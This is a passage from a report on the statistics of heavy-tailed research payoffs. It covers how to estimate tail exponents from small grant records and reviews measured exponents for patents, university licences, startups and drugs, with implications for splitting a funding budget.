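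*Ordering of multivariate probability distributions with respect to extreme portfolio losses* (2010) finds no switch for elliptical distributions, a symmetric family that includes the multivariate normal. In the simplest heavy-tailed member of the family, one random multiplier scales the payoffs of all the projects, and their directions vary. A huge multiplier produces enormous gains on some projects and enormous losses on others, which largely cancel in a spread portfolio. Splitting a budget into a hundred equal grants makes the distribution of the total payoff one tenth as wide as for a single grant at every α, just as in the normal case. At α = 0.5, the split cuts the chances of a very large gain and of a very large loss to about a third of those for a single grant. If the projects were independent, with the same individual payoff distributions, the split would instead raise both chances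 tenfold, because an extreme payoff would usually occur alone, with nothing to cancel it.

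## Estimating the tail exponent from few observations

How a fund should split its money often depends on whether the tail exponent α is above or below 1, but the fund may have little data beyond its own record for estimating α. The staff choose a measure of payoff, list every project including the failures, plot the payoffs on logarithmic axes, choose a threshold, estimate α from the payoffs above it, and report an interval for the estimate. The interval is usually wide because few projects lie in the tail.

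### Preparing and plotting the record

The measure should be an amount of value per dollar, on a scale with no upper limit. Reviewers' scores from 1 to 5 can't have a heavy tail, whatever the projects achieved. The zero point matters too, because most estimators use ratios between payoffs. A project that returns 3 per dollar has 1.5 times the payoff of one that returns 2, but twice the payoff if the staff first subtract the dollar spent.

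The record should include failures as zeros. Suppose a fund has made 200 grants, of which 120 returned nothing and 4 returned more than 50 per dollar. The estimated chance of returning more than 50 is 2%. Dropping the failures raises it to 5%, so the fund would expect two and a half times as many hits as it should from the next round. Zeros have no logarithm, so analysts sometimes replace them with a tiny positive number. Sasaki and Wang (2020), in *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality*, examined this practice in a supermarket chain's market shares. The replacement gave the regression errors such a heavy tail that their test rejected a finite mean.

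For each payoff x, the staff then plot the share of all projects that returned more than x. On logarithmic axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line with slope −α. Many analysts fit a line to a histogram instead, which can give badly wrong estimates. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 values with a tail exponent of 1.5. Fitting a line to the logarithm of the histogram gave an estimate of 0.39 with equal bins and 0.19 with bins that widen towards the tail. The standard errors were small, so an analyst would have confidently reported an infinite mean when the true mean was finite. Fitting a line to the share of values above each x, on logarithmic axes, gave 1.49.

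A straight log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

### The Hill estimator on ten payoffs

If payoffs above a threshold u follow a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of X/u averages 1/α. Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator is the reciprocal of that average. With the payoffs ordered from the largest, X_1, downwards, the estimate from the k largest is

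α̂ = k / [ln(X_1/u) + ln(X_2/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)],

where u is the next payoff down, X_(k+1).

Suppose ten projects returned 40, 12, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1.1, 0.4, 0 and 0 per dollar. With k = 5, the threshold is 2, and dividing the five larger returns by it gives 20, 6, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The logarithms of these ratios are 3.00, 1.79, 1.25, 0.92 and 0.41, which add up to 7.36, so α̂ = 5/7.36 = 0.68.

If the best project had returned 80 instead of 40, the average payoff would rise from 7.1 to 11.1, but the Hill estimate would move only to 0.62. The estimator is much less sensitive than the average to one extreme value because it uses logarithms. However, it is sensitive to the zero point, and subtracting the dollar spent from every payoff lowers the estimate to 0.50.

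The standard error is about α̂/√k, which is 0.30 here, so a 95% interval based on the normal approximation runs from 0.08 to 1.27. That approximation is poor for five payoffs. If the tail is exactly Pareto, the staff can instead multiply the estimate by the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, each divided by 2k, which gives 0.22 to 1.39. The Hill estimate is also, on average, k/(k − 1) times the true exponent, which makes it 25% too high for five payoffs and 5% too high for twenty.

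Some projects will still be producing value when the staff draw up the list. If the best of the ten is unfinished, its value of 40 is only a lower bound. Its logarithm stays in the sum, but it no longer counts in the numerator, so the estimate falls to 4/7.36, or 0.54. *Bayesian composite confidence interval for the tail index under randomly right-censored data* (2024) develops an interval for such records. *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data* (2020) covers records in which the largest values are hidden. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and the top 1% hidden, an interval built from a fixed number of top values was about half as long as the maximum-likelihood interval and covered the true exponent 93% of the time.

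### Choosing the threshold

The Hill estimate depends on k. For the ten payoffs it is 0.88 with k = 2, 0.91 with 3, 0.75 with 4, 0.68 with 5 and 0.55 with 6. A graph of these values against k is a Hill plot, and the usual advice is to take the estimate from a stretch where the curve is flat. This plot has no convincing flat stretch.

A threshold that is too low includes payoffs that don't follow the power law, which biases the estimate. One that is too high leaves too few payoffs to estimate from. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, setting the threshold too low distorted the estimate far more than setting it somewhat too high. Chen and Wang give the top 1% to 5% of observations as a rough guide, and Clauset and colleagues mention the largest tenth or the largest √n as common choices in finance. For a hundred grants, these rules keep between one and ten payoffs.

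Clauset and colleagues prefer to choose the threshold by a rule rather than by reading a graph. The analyst fits a power law to the data above each candidate threshold, measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, and keeps the threshold where that gap is smallest. The rule needs about 1,000 observations in the tail to locate the threshold well, though fewer may be enough if the power law starts abruptly. Most grantmakers have fewer projects than that in total, so they should report the estimated exponent at several thresholds.

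### Rank-size regression and the generalized Pareto fit

The rank-size regression ranks the k largest payoffs, with the largest ranked 1, and fits a straight line to log(rank) against log(payoff). The estimate of α is minus the slope. Gabaix and Ibragimov showed in 2011 that subtracting 1/2 from each rank removes most of the small-sample bias. For the five largest of the ten payoffs, the estimate is 0.64 without this correction and 0.88 with it. Gabaix and Ibragimov also showed that the standard error printed by regression software is wrong, and that the correct one is about α̂ × √(2/k).

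*COVID-19* (2020) notes that the regression tends to be less sensitive than the Hill estimator to the choice of k and copes better with dependent data and imperfect power laws. But its standard error is 1.41 times the Hill estimator's, so it needs twice as many observations for the same precision. The regression is preferable when the Hill plot is unstable, and *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) recommends using it alongside other methods.

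The generalized Pareto fit uses the amounts Y by which payoffs exceed the threshold. For a wide class of distributions and a high enough threshold,

P(Y > y) ≈ (1 + ξ·y/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β is a width and ξ is the shape parameter, 1/α for a power law. The analyst chooses ξ and β together by maximum likelihood. The fit doesn't assume a power law, since ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail and a negative ξ gives a ceiling. It also doesn't depend on the zero point, because subtracting a dollar from every payoff leaves the excesses unchanged. It is preferable when the staff doubt that the tail is a power law or can't agree on where zero lies. Estimating two parameters costs precision, and when α is near 1 the standard error is about twice that of the Hill estimator.

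The next table gives 95% intervals for an estimate of exactly 1.0, from the large-sample formulas.

| Method | 20 tail observations | 100 tail observations |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Rank-size regression | 0.38 to 1.62 | 0.72 to 1.28 |
| Generalized Pareto | 0.12 to 1.88 | 0.61 to 1.39 |

With 20 tail observations, no method can rule out either an infinite mean (α ≤ 1) or a finite one (α > 1). By the single-big-jump formula, splitting a budget into a hundred equal grants instead of making one grant multiplies the chance of a very large total by 7.6 if α = 0.56 and by 0.13 if α = 1.44.

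### How many projects it takes

The Hill estimate of the tail exponent α has standard error α/√k, where k is the number of tail observations. An estimate equal to the true α therefore lies two standard errors from 1 when k = (2α/(1 − α))². If the tail is the top 5% of projects, the fund needs twenty projects for each tail observation.

| True α | Tail observations | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22 | 440 |
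| 0.8 | 64 | 1,280 |
| 0.9 | 324 | 6,480 |
| 1.1 | 484 | 9,680 |
| 1.2 | 144 | 2,880 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 720 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because half the time the estimate will be closer to 1 than the true value is, and so fall within two standard errors of 1. To have a four-in-five chance of telling 0.9 from 1.0, the fund would need about 650 tail observations, or 13,000 projects.

Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 observations as a rule of thumb for estimating the exponent reliably. That is enough to describe a distribution, but an estimate of 1.0 would still have an interval from 0.72 to 1.28. A better estimator won't help much. According to *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026), Viharos showed in 2008 that for Pareto data, large errors in the Hill estimator already become rarer at the best possible rate as the number of observations grows.

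### Errors and how they show up

An unstable Hill plot often means that the tail isn't yet a power law at the thresholds in use. In *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, Ghosh and Resnick (2009) simulated 100,000 values from a distribution whose tail was a power law with exponent 2 multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The Hill estimate wasn't close to 2 for any k.

The estimated tail exponent for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta can fall above or below 1, depending on the threshold. Chen and Wang's estimate of 0.85 comes from the top 5% of fires. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, found the same value from the 571 fires that cost at least 25,000 Canadian dollars, but 0.94 from the 293 largest and 1.17 from the 142 largest. For stable losses, spreading over a hundred independent risks widens the distribution if the exponent is 0.85 but halves its width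 if it is 1.17. Klar concludes that the data favour a finite mean with an infinite variance. This is reasonable but not secure, because the Hill formula gives a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.36 for the estimate from 142 fires, which extends below 1.

A small sample can be enough to tell whether the mean is infinite when α is far from 1. Klar's nuclear accident data contain only 125 costs above $10 million, and his estimates of α vary between 0.40 and 0.78 as the threshold changes, but he still judges an infinite mean very likely.

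Missing projects distort the estimated exponent more when the chance of being recorded depends on the size of the payoff. Suppose a payoff four times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, because people remember successes. Over the range where this holds, a true exponent of 1.5 looks like 1.0. The sign of this problem is a plot that flattens towards its lower end, together with far fewer projects in the record than in the fund's payment ledger. Adding back the projects that paid nothing doesn't correct the estimate, because some modest successes are missing too.

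Pooling different populations also bends the plot. If 90% of projects have α = 2 and 10% have α = 0.8, all with a minimum payoff of 1, the local slope is about 1.9 near the minimum and 1.4 around a payoff of 6, and it approaches 0.8 at very high payoffs. If the tail gets shallower at higher payoffs, the staff should separate, say, basic research from product development and fit each group alone, though the groups may then have too few tail observations.

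Rounding produces ties near the bottom of the tail. A payoff equal to the threshold u, the smallest payoff kept in the tail, adds zero to the sum of logarithms, which makes the sum too small and the estimate too high. In a test by Clauset and colleagues on whole numbers with a true exponent of 1.5, the ordinary formula gave 3.46. If payoffs are rounded to the nearest unit, replacing u with u − 1/2 makes the estimate accurate to within a percent or two once u is about 6 units or more. Without the correction, u has to be about 100 units for the same accuracy.

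Klar's wind data consist of 40 losses, rounded to the nearest million dollars. Earlier Pareto fits to these data gave exponents between 0.6 and 0.8, and formal tests didn't reject the Pareto model. Klar estimates an exponent of 0.79 from all the losses but 2.89 from the ten largest, which is strong evidence against a single power law.

Insurers often check a generalized Pareto model with a mean-excess plot, which shows, for each threshold u, the average excess over u among payoffs larger than u. If the mean is finite, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so a measured slope b gives the estimate ξ = b/(1 + b). This estimate is below 1 for every positive b, so it implies a finite mean even when the true mean is infinite. Ghosh and Resnick simulated 50,000 Pareto values with α = 0.5, for which ξ is 2 and the mean is infinite. The slope was about 7,781, which gives ξ = 0.9999. They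 proved that the plot converges to a random curve, not a line, when the mean is infinite.

Klar proposes a replacement that works at any α. For every pair of payoffs above u, the analyst divides their absolute difference by their sum, then averages these ratios. The average is the same at every u if and only if the payoffs are Pareto, in which case it equals 0.57 at α = 0.5, 0.39 at α = 1 and 0.23 at α = 2. In simulations at α = 1, Klar's 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 91% of the time with an effective sample size of 10, and nearly 95% of the time with 80.

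### Lognormal payoffs that look like power laws

A payoff is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, which happens when many independent factors multiply. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, the payoff's mean is finite, but at the 98th percentile the slope of the plot on logarithmic axes is about 0.8, the same as for a power law with an infinite mean. The slope passes 1 only at a payoff that about one project in 280 exceeds. In a very large sample, the Hill estimate would be 0.80 from the top 5%, 0.98 from the top 1% and 1.20 from the top 0.1%.

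A fund with a few hundred projects would therefore see data that look like a power law with an infinite mean. The mean is actually finite, at 90 times the median, and 62% of it comes from payoffs beyond the point where the slope passes 1. The fund has never observed most of those payoffs.

To tell a power law from a lognormal, Clauset and colleagues compare how probable the data are under each fitted model and use a p-value to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. In their simulations, picking the more probable model without checking the p-value often gave the wrong answer in moderate samples. With the check, errors fell to a few per thousand, because they left the choice open when the data were insufficient. They also found that 100 or fewer observations from a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 2 are usually too few to rule out a power law.

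The local slope of the tail over the range of realistic targets matters more than the true mean when deciding how to split a budget. If payoffs are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 3, two equal grants are more likely than one to exceed any target up to about the 99.5th percentile of a single project's payoff, even though the mean is finite. Only a funder with a higher target needs to know whether the payoffs are really lognormal.

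### Tests for an infinite mean

Several formal tests check whether the mean is finite. Sasaki and Wang take a finite mean as the null hypothesis. They subtract the smallest of the k largest values from each of those values and divide by their range. The joint distribution of the results is known and depends only on ξ, so a likelihood ratio can compare values of ξ below 1 with values above it. The number k is fixed in advance and can be as small as 3, which suits small samples, where there is no sensible rule for how to increase k with the sample size.

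Lorenzo Trapani's 2016 test takes an infinite mean as its null hypothesis. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) applied it to labour productivity in firms from five European countries. The test clearly rejected an infinite mean but couldn't reject an infinite variance.

With little data, tests of the null hypothesis that the mean is finite and tests of the null that it is infinite both usually fail to reject. A fund with 20 tail observations could therefore cite Sasaki and Wang's test in support of a finite mean or Trapani's in support of an infinite one. Either result would be weak evidence, and a careful report would give both.

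Tests also cannot establish from data alone whether a mean is finite. Klar cites work by Joseph Romano on this problem. Replacing any finite-mean payoff, once in a billion projects, with a draw from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 makes the mean infinite, but no realistic record could reveal the change. Every test therefore has to assume that the tail beyond the data continues the pattern within it.

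Tests that compare averages are unreliable too. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) studies the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to judge whether two forecasts have the same average error. When the mean is undefined, the test rejects less often than its stated error rate, however large the sample. A comparison of two funds' average returns would have the same weakness. Resampling the record doesn't help, because *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) shows that when the variance is infinite, the bootstrap distribution of an average stays random even in very large samples. The paper provides a test that detects this failure.

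### Recent work on small samples and Bayesian estimates

Much recent work tries to make confidence intervals more reliable when k is small. *Perturbation-based Inference for Extreme Value Index* (2025) builds an interval by repeatedly adding noise to the payoffs above the threshold and re-estimating. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) corrects the Hill estimator's bias. On a set of file sizes, the line based on its estimate followed the tail better than the line based on the Hill estimate. Its simulations use samples of 500, which is large for a grantmaker.

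*Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (2025) works with samples of 5 to 50. Its method performs well on power laws, but for exponential and lognormal data, the tail must be limited to about the top 0.1% to avoid bias. Getting five tail observations would then require about 5,000 projects.

A Bayesian estimate can combine a short record with what the staff believed beforehand. For Pareto tails, if the prior for α is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, then after k tail payoffs whose logarithms add up to S, the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape a + k and rate b + S. For the ten payoffs, k = 5 and S = 7.36. Someone whose prior had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise their probability that the mean payoff is infinite from 57% to 80%. With a prior mean of 1.5 and the same standard deviation, the probability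 would rise from 15% to 47%.

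## Measured exponents for patents, startups and research

Economists have estimated tail exponents for patents, licences, startups and new drugs since the 1990s, and most of their estimates are below 1, in the infinite-mean range. But the samples are small and nearly all measure commercial profit, so a research funder has to adjust the estimates before using them.

### Estimates from patents, licences, startups and drugs

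The widest set of estimates comes from Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*. They used five kinds of data:

- The owners' own valuations of 772 German and 222 American inventions. Each owner had applied for a German patent in 1977 and paid DM 16,075 in fees to keep it in force until 1995.
- Royalties on patents that universities had licensed to companies. Harvard's covered 118 bundles of patents from 1977 to 1995, and those of six other research universities covered 350 to 466 bundles in each year from 1991 to 1994.
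- Gains and losses on 1,053 startup investments that American venture capital firms made between 1969 and 1988, from records compiled by Venture Economics and Horsley Keogh.
- The share prices, up to the end of 1995, of high-technology companies that had venture backing and first sold shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO) between 1983 and 1986.
- Discounted profits on 98 drugs that reached the American market in the 1970s and 66 that reached it between 1980 and 1984.

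For each dataset, they estimated the tail exponent directly with a rank-size regression. The table shows their fits to roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample. They report no confidence intervals, so the intervals here are calculated from the regression's large-sample standard error.

| Data | Projects | Projects in the tail | α | 95% interval | Top tenth's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
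| German patents | 772 | 81 | 0.87 | 0.60 to 1.14 | 88% |
| American patents | 222 | 63 | 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.58 | 81–85% |
| Harvard licences | 118 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.35 to 1.07 | 84% |
| Six universities' licences, four years | 350–466 | 153–233 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.49 to 0.78 | 92–93% |
| Startups, Venture Economics | 383 | 136 | 0.97 | 0.74 to 1.20 | 62% |
| Startups, Horsley Keogh | 670 | 285 | 0.90 | 0.75 to 1.05 | 59% |
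| IPO companies | 110 | 13 | 0.82 | 0.19 to 1.45 | 62% |
| Drugs, 1970s | 98 | 23 | 1.22 | 0.51 to 1.93 | 55% |
| Drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 17 | 1.36 | 0.45 to 2.27 | 48% |

Only the American patents and the six universities' licences have intervals wholly below 1. The licence estimates come from the same universities in consecutive years, so they amount to little more than one estimate. The drug exponents are above 1, but their intervals are so wide that they don't contradict the rest. These exponents may also be too high, because the profit figures are based on the same margin for every drug, and best-selling drugs plausibly have higher margins.

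Most of the estimates probably err in the other direction and are too low. When Scherer and colleagues plotted individual projects on logarithmic axes, the curves got steeper as value rose, so a low threshold for the tail makes the exponent too small. For some samples they knew only how many projects fell into each value band, and they extended the tail down to the edge of a band. As a result, the tail includes 44% to 57% of the university licences and 43% of the Horsley Keogh startups. The German patent estimate of 0.87 uses only about the top tenth of the patents, so it is the most trustworthy patent figure in this respect.

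Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, paid more attention to the threshold. They used the Hill estimator with a data-driven cut-off for patent citations and Harvard's licence revenues. For Dutch and British surveys in which owners valued their own patents, they used maximum likelihood for grouped data, with several definitions of the tail. They found exponents of around 0.7 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for citations. Harvard's licences appear in both studies, so the two sets of estimates aren't fully independent.

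Chen and Wang cite the 2007 published version of this work as evidence that some innovation returns have an infinite mean. Chen and colleagues add corporate innovative output as another example, citing a 2020 paper by Choi and Lee.

### Lognormal growth and the age of the data

Some researchers doubt that these returns follow a power law. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, judged royalties, drug profits and startup returns to be closer to lognormal. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, fitted three distributions to the high-value tail of the German patent survey, and the lognormal fit better than the Pareto. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look lognormal overall, but argue that their tails are fatter than a lognormal's.

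A lognormal distribution can fit the IPO companies' payoffs closely. The logarithm of a lognormal payoff has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3, while the logarithm of a Pareto payoff has skewness 2 and kurtosis 9. For 53 companies in 1995, the log payoffs had skewness −0.03 and kurtosis 3.09. This rules out a Pareto distribution over the whole range, but 53 companies are too few to determine the shape of the top few per cent.

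Scherer and colleagues then simulated 100 companies to see what kind of growth would produce such a distribution. Each started at $1,000 and grew by 1.03% a month on average, with a random monthly error whose standard deviation was 18.6%, as in the real share prices. After ten years the top ten held 67% of the value, compared with 62% for the top tenth of the real companies. The exponent for the top 25 was 1.00.

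The simulated returns have a finite mean by construction, even though an exponent of 1.00 would normally suggest an infinite one. After ten years, the logarithm of a company's value has a standard deviation of about 2, and a lognormal distribution that wide has a local slope below 1 except in about the top 5%. Ordinary random growth would therefore give roughly the startup estimates of 0.90 and 0.97. An estimate of 0.7 from the top quarter would need a log standard deviation of about 3, which is a lot of random variation.

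The exponent also depends on how long the companies have had to grow. In the simulation, the top quarter had an exponent of 2.29 after two years, 1.23 after four and 1.00 after ten. Among the real companies, the top thirteen had exponents of 1.25 in 1987, 0.95 in 1991 and 0.72 in 1995. The 1995 figure includes Microsoft, which the first search for companies had missed. Without it, the table's estimate is 0.82. The same portfolio's estimated exponent was therefore in the finite-mean range in 1987 and in the infinite-mean range in 1995.

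Research takes longer to pay off than a share listing, so exponent estimates from young grants will tend to be too high. In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber model a discovery's value as the sum of all later benefits, discounted to the year of the discovery. They suspect the true tail is heavier than their model's, because the benefits of discoveries like the transistor and antibiotics last so long.

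### Whether large portfolios average out

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top tenth of projects captured 48% to 93% of the returns in their samples. They therefore argue that evaluators should look at a technology programme's few big successes and not mark it down for its many failures. They also say that a programme often has to support a sizeable number of projects to be reasonably sure of a notable success. If a notable success is a project in the top 1%, a programme needs about 230 independent projects for a 90% chance of at least one.

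They also conclude that even a large number of projects can't diversify away the variability. Under a power law with α below 1, this is true for any number of projects. At α = 0.5, the upper quartile of a large portfolio's return per dollar is about 13 times the lower quartile, whether the portfolio has a thousand projects or a million.

Diversification works better if returns are lognormal, but it can take a very large number of projects. With a log standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the average return is 73% of the mean for 100 projects, 23% for 1,000 and 7% for 10,000. With a log standard deviation of 3, it is still about 90% of the mean for 10,000 projects. No ordinary research fund makes 10,000 comparable grants, so Scherer and Harhoff's conclusion holds in practice under either model.

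With infinite-mean Pareto gains, splitting an investment more evenly across projects makes the total return more likely to exceed any given level, even though that return remains hard to forecast. Scherer and Harhoff's advice to fund many projects is therefore consistent with their warning not to expect a predictable total when the heavy tail is a gain.

The IPO companies illustrate the unpredictability, because one company can change the judgement on the whole strategy. Scherer and colleagues imagined putting $1,000 into each of 110 companies and keeping the money in the NASDAQ index before each listing and after any takeover or delisting. By the end of 1995 the $110,000 had become $534,580, against $501,908 for the index alone, a difference they call insignificant. An investor who had also held Microsoft would have had another $129,958 and beaten the index by 31%.

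### Buying broadly or picking a few startups

Venture investors disagree about whether to buy a small stake in nearly every credible startup or to back a few heavily. The case for buying broadly starts from the fact that a few companies hold much of the value. Three of the 110 IPO companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) made up 39% of the final $534,580. An investor who picked ten of the 110 at random had a 75% chance of missing all three, and the other 107 companies averaged only $3,055 per $1,000 invested, a third less than the index. Portfolios that included at least one of the three did much better, so picking ten and buying all 110 had the same average return. Picking ten was riskier, which is enough for a risk-averse investor to favour buying broadly.

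For an investor who mainly wants a very large total, whether more stakes help depends on the exponent α, and the effect is small. By the single-big-jump formula, going from 20 equal stakes to 100 multiplies the chance of a very large total by 5^(1−α). This factor falls from 1.5 to 0.7 across the Venture Economics interval for α, 0.74 to 1.20, and is 1.05 at the central estimate of 0.97.

So even a little skill can outweigh breadth. Suppose a firm can choose 20 companies that each pay q times as much as an ordinary company would with the same luck. Its chance of a very large total matches that of 100 ordinary companies when q = 5^((1−α)/α):

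| Tail exponent α | How much better the 20 picks must be |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.97 | 5% |
| 1.2 | no better (they can be 24% worse) |

When the exponent is 0.9 or above, as in both startup samples, the dispute depends mostly on whether investors can pick good startups. At 0.7, a firm would need to be extraordinarily good at picking them.

Share prices give some evidence on whether investors can pick winners. Scherer and colleagues regressed the monthly price changes of each of 53 companies on the index and looked for a steady upward drift that the index did not explain. Four companies, Microsoft, Concord, Adobe and Compaq, had a significant one. Chance would produce one or two, and 52 of the 53 were in the sample because they had survived to 1995, which favours companies with upward drift. They also checked whether the trend of the first three years continued. Of the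 19 companies whose early trend was upward and had a significant effect later, six kept rising and 13 reversed.

In the simulation of identical companies, three of the four most valuable companies after ten years had already been among the top thirteen after four years. An investor who had backed those early leaders would seem good at picking winners, although every company had the same prospects every month. The company in second place after four years finished 28th.

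But this evidence is about listed shares, whose prices already reflect what other investors know. A venture firm invests before there is a public price, and may learn things from meeting the founders that nobody else knows. The random walk after the IPO therefore doesn't rule out considerable skill in choosing startups before it.

In a more detailed simulation, Scherer and colleagues let several firms race to exploit each opportunity. The simulated profits were closer to the real ones when the number of competitors didn't depend on the size of the opportunity. If firms could see which opportunities were largest, more of them should enter those races. Scherer and colleagues suggest that either the size of an opportunity is very hard to predict, or firms have specialised abilities and can't switch to the largest opportunities. If the first explanation is right, investors will also find it hard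 to pick them.

On balance, an investor without a record of successful predictions should buy broadly, because doing so greatly reduces the chance of missing every winner and lowers the chance of a huge return only modestly, if at all. A firm with such a record could reasonably hold 20 companies. A narrow portfolio also leaves a firm time to help each company, a benefit that the datasets on startup returns don't measure separately.

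### From commercial profit to research grants

A research grant differs from a patent or a startup in several ways that could change the exponent.

**Private and social value.** Data on patents, royalties and startup returns measure what the owner earned, but research funders usually care about the value to everyone. If social value is private value times an independent multiplier with a thinner tail, the exponent doesn't change. If the multiplier has the heavier tail, social value takes on the multiplier's exponent. If the biggest successes also spill over the most, the exponent falls. For example, if social value grows as private value to the power 1.2, an exponent of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Social value is therefore probably at least as heavy-tailed as private value, but neither Scherer and colleagues nor Silverberg and Verspagen measured it.

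Citations probably compress differences in value, so Silverberg and Verspagen's exponents of 3 to 5 for citations are weak evidence that returns have finite variance. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) compared 964 surveyed inventions with their later citations and found that value and citations are related. If the most cited patents were also the most valuable, exponents of 3 to 5 for citations and 0.7 for returns would mean that value grows as roughly the fourth to seventh power of citations. A patent with twice the citations would then be worth 20 to 140 times as much. A funder who scores grants by citations would conclude that payoffs have finite variance and badly underrate the best grants.

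Deciding how to split a budget requires knowing the payoff per dollar, but patent valuations, royalties and drug profits are measured per item, and items differ in cost. If a project's cost and its value per dollar are independent, whichever has the heavier tail determines the exponent for value per project. A heavy-tailed distribution of costs can therefore make value per project look more heavy-tailed than value per dollar. The IPO study avoids this problem by using the same $1,000 investment in each company, but its exponent is estimated from only 13 companies.

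Sornette and Zajdenweber estimate exponents for both revenue and the ratio of revenue to budget, though for films. They use show business as a stand-in for research because it also depends on talent, investment and luck, and because its revenues are published. The exponent was 1.3 for the worldwide revenues of the 100 biggest films of 1993 and about 1.55 for the 20 largest ratios of revenue to budget that year. The difference is in the expected direction, but with 20 films the rank-size interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 2.5. It is also unknown whether returns on research are distributed like returns on films. Their exponents for other creative work range from about 1 for scientists' publication counts to 2.7 for the hundred most successful singers.

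**Survivors.** The German survey included only inventions whose owners paid the patent fees for the full term. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues found that such patents are significantly more cited than those whose owners let them lapse. This selection probably has little effect on the exponent, because owners seldom let a very valuable patent lapse, so the top of the distribution is probably almost complete. But it makes the chance of a large payoff look much higher than it is, because the survey omits the many patents that were worth little.

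We can guess how many failures are missing from other data. Scherer and colleagues use figures that Edwin Mansfield and his students collected in the 1970s from 16 chemical, drug, electronics and petroleum companies. Of the projects, 57% met their technical goals. Of those, 65% were brought to market, and 74% of the marketed projects earned an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27%. These were mostly large, established companies, so a funder of speculative research should expect a lower rate.

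Scherer and colleagues also tested whether uncertain success alone could produce a heavy tail. They gave 156 simulated firms the same potential profit and multiplied it by three random factors with Mansfield's averages. The most profitable quarter of firms had an exponent of 4.33, and the top tenth earned only 24% of the profit. In more detailed simulations, the exponent for the top quarter ranged from 2.65 to 4.87 when potential profits varied evenly over a limited range. It fell as low as 1.1 when they drew potential profits from the very unequal sizes of American manufacturing industries.

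Much of the heavy tail in commercial innovation thus seems to come from differences in market size. If a fund's projects all address the same problem, they share one opportunity and differ mainly in how likely they are to work and how much of the problem they solve, so their payoffs may have a much thinner tail than patent values do. In a fund that supports research across many unrelated fields, the projects also differ in the size of their opportunities.

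A project can't reduce the probability of a disaster by more than the probability itself, so its payoff has a ceiling. Whether an infinite-mean model is still useful depends on how far this ceiling is above an ordinary success. Suppose the probability is 10% and payoffs are Pareto with α = 0.7. If the smallest successful grant lowers the probability by one in ten million, the ceiling is a million times higher than that, and the chance that any of 100 successful grants reaches it is 0.6%. The infinite-mean model then accurately describes anything the fund is likely to see. If the smallest success lowers the probability by one in ten thousand, the ceiling is only a thousand times higher, and the chance that at least one grant reaches it is 55%, so an infinite-mean model would be seriously misleading.

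The projects also share the ceiling, so once one has removed most of the risk, the others have little left to remove. Their combined payoff is then less than the sum of their separate payoffs. Patents and startups rarely have this problem, because one company's success doesn't usually exhaust the market for the rest.

### What range the evidence allows

The measurements support an exponent between roughly 0.6 and 1.0 for the private value of patents, licences and startups, in the part of the tail that the samples reach. Any exponent for larger values or for other activities, including publicly funded science, is based on analogy. The datasets of Scherer and colleagues, Silverberg and Verspagen, and Sornette and Zajdenweber contain no AI safety research, so their exponents are not estimates for it.

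An exponent of about 0.6 to 1.5 seems defensible for the value per dollar of research grants. The lower end comes from the university licences. The American patents gave a lower exponent, 0.43, but Scherer and colleagues had to assume an average value for the most valuable patents because the top band had no upper limit. The upper end allows for the exponents measured for drugs and for the ratio of film revenue to budget, and for the possibility that the distribution is lognormal, in which case the exponent would rise further out in the tail. Splitting a budget into a hundred equal grants instead of making a single grant multiplies the chance of a very large total by 6 if the exponent is 0.6 and by 0.1 if it is 1.5.

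Research funding spread over many unrelated fields probably has an exponent in the lower half of the range, because its opportunities are unequal, its benefits spill over and its results take decades to mature. Work on a single bounded problem, such as AI safety, probably has an exponent nearer the upper half, though the evidence for this is a simulation and an argument about ceilings on returns. Neither exponent is known well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.

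Better records could narrow the range:

- The records should cover every grant in a cohort, with the amount spent and the failures included. Lists of successes give neither the value per dollar nor the chance of any payoff.
- Someone should value the same cohort repeatedly over at least ten years. If the exponent is still falling at the last valuation, the funder should treat it as an upper limit.
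- Funders would have to pool their data. With 2,000 comparable grants, the top 5% is 100 projects, and a Hill estimate of 0.8 would have an interval of 0.64 to 0.96.
- For work on a bounded problem, an estimate of how much an ordinary successful project achieves relative to the whole problem may be worth more than a better estimate of α. It takes far fewer grants to find out.

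## Choosing a rule when the expected payoff is infinite, undefined or unknown

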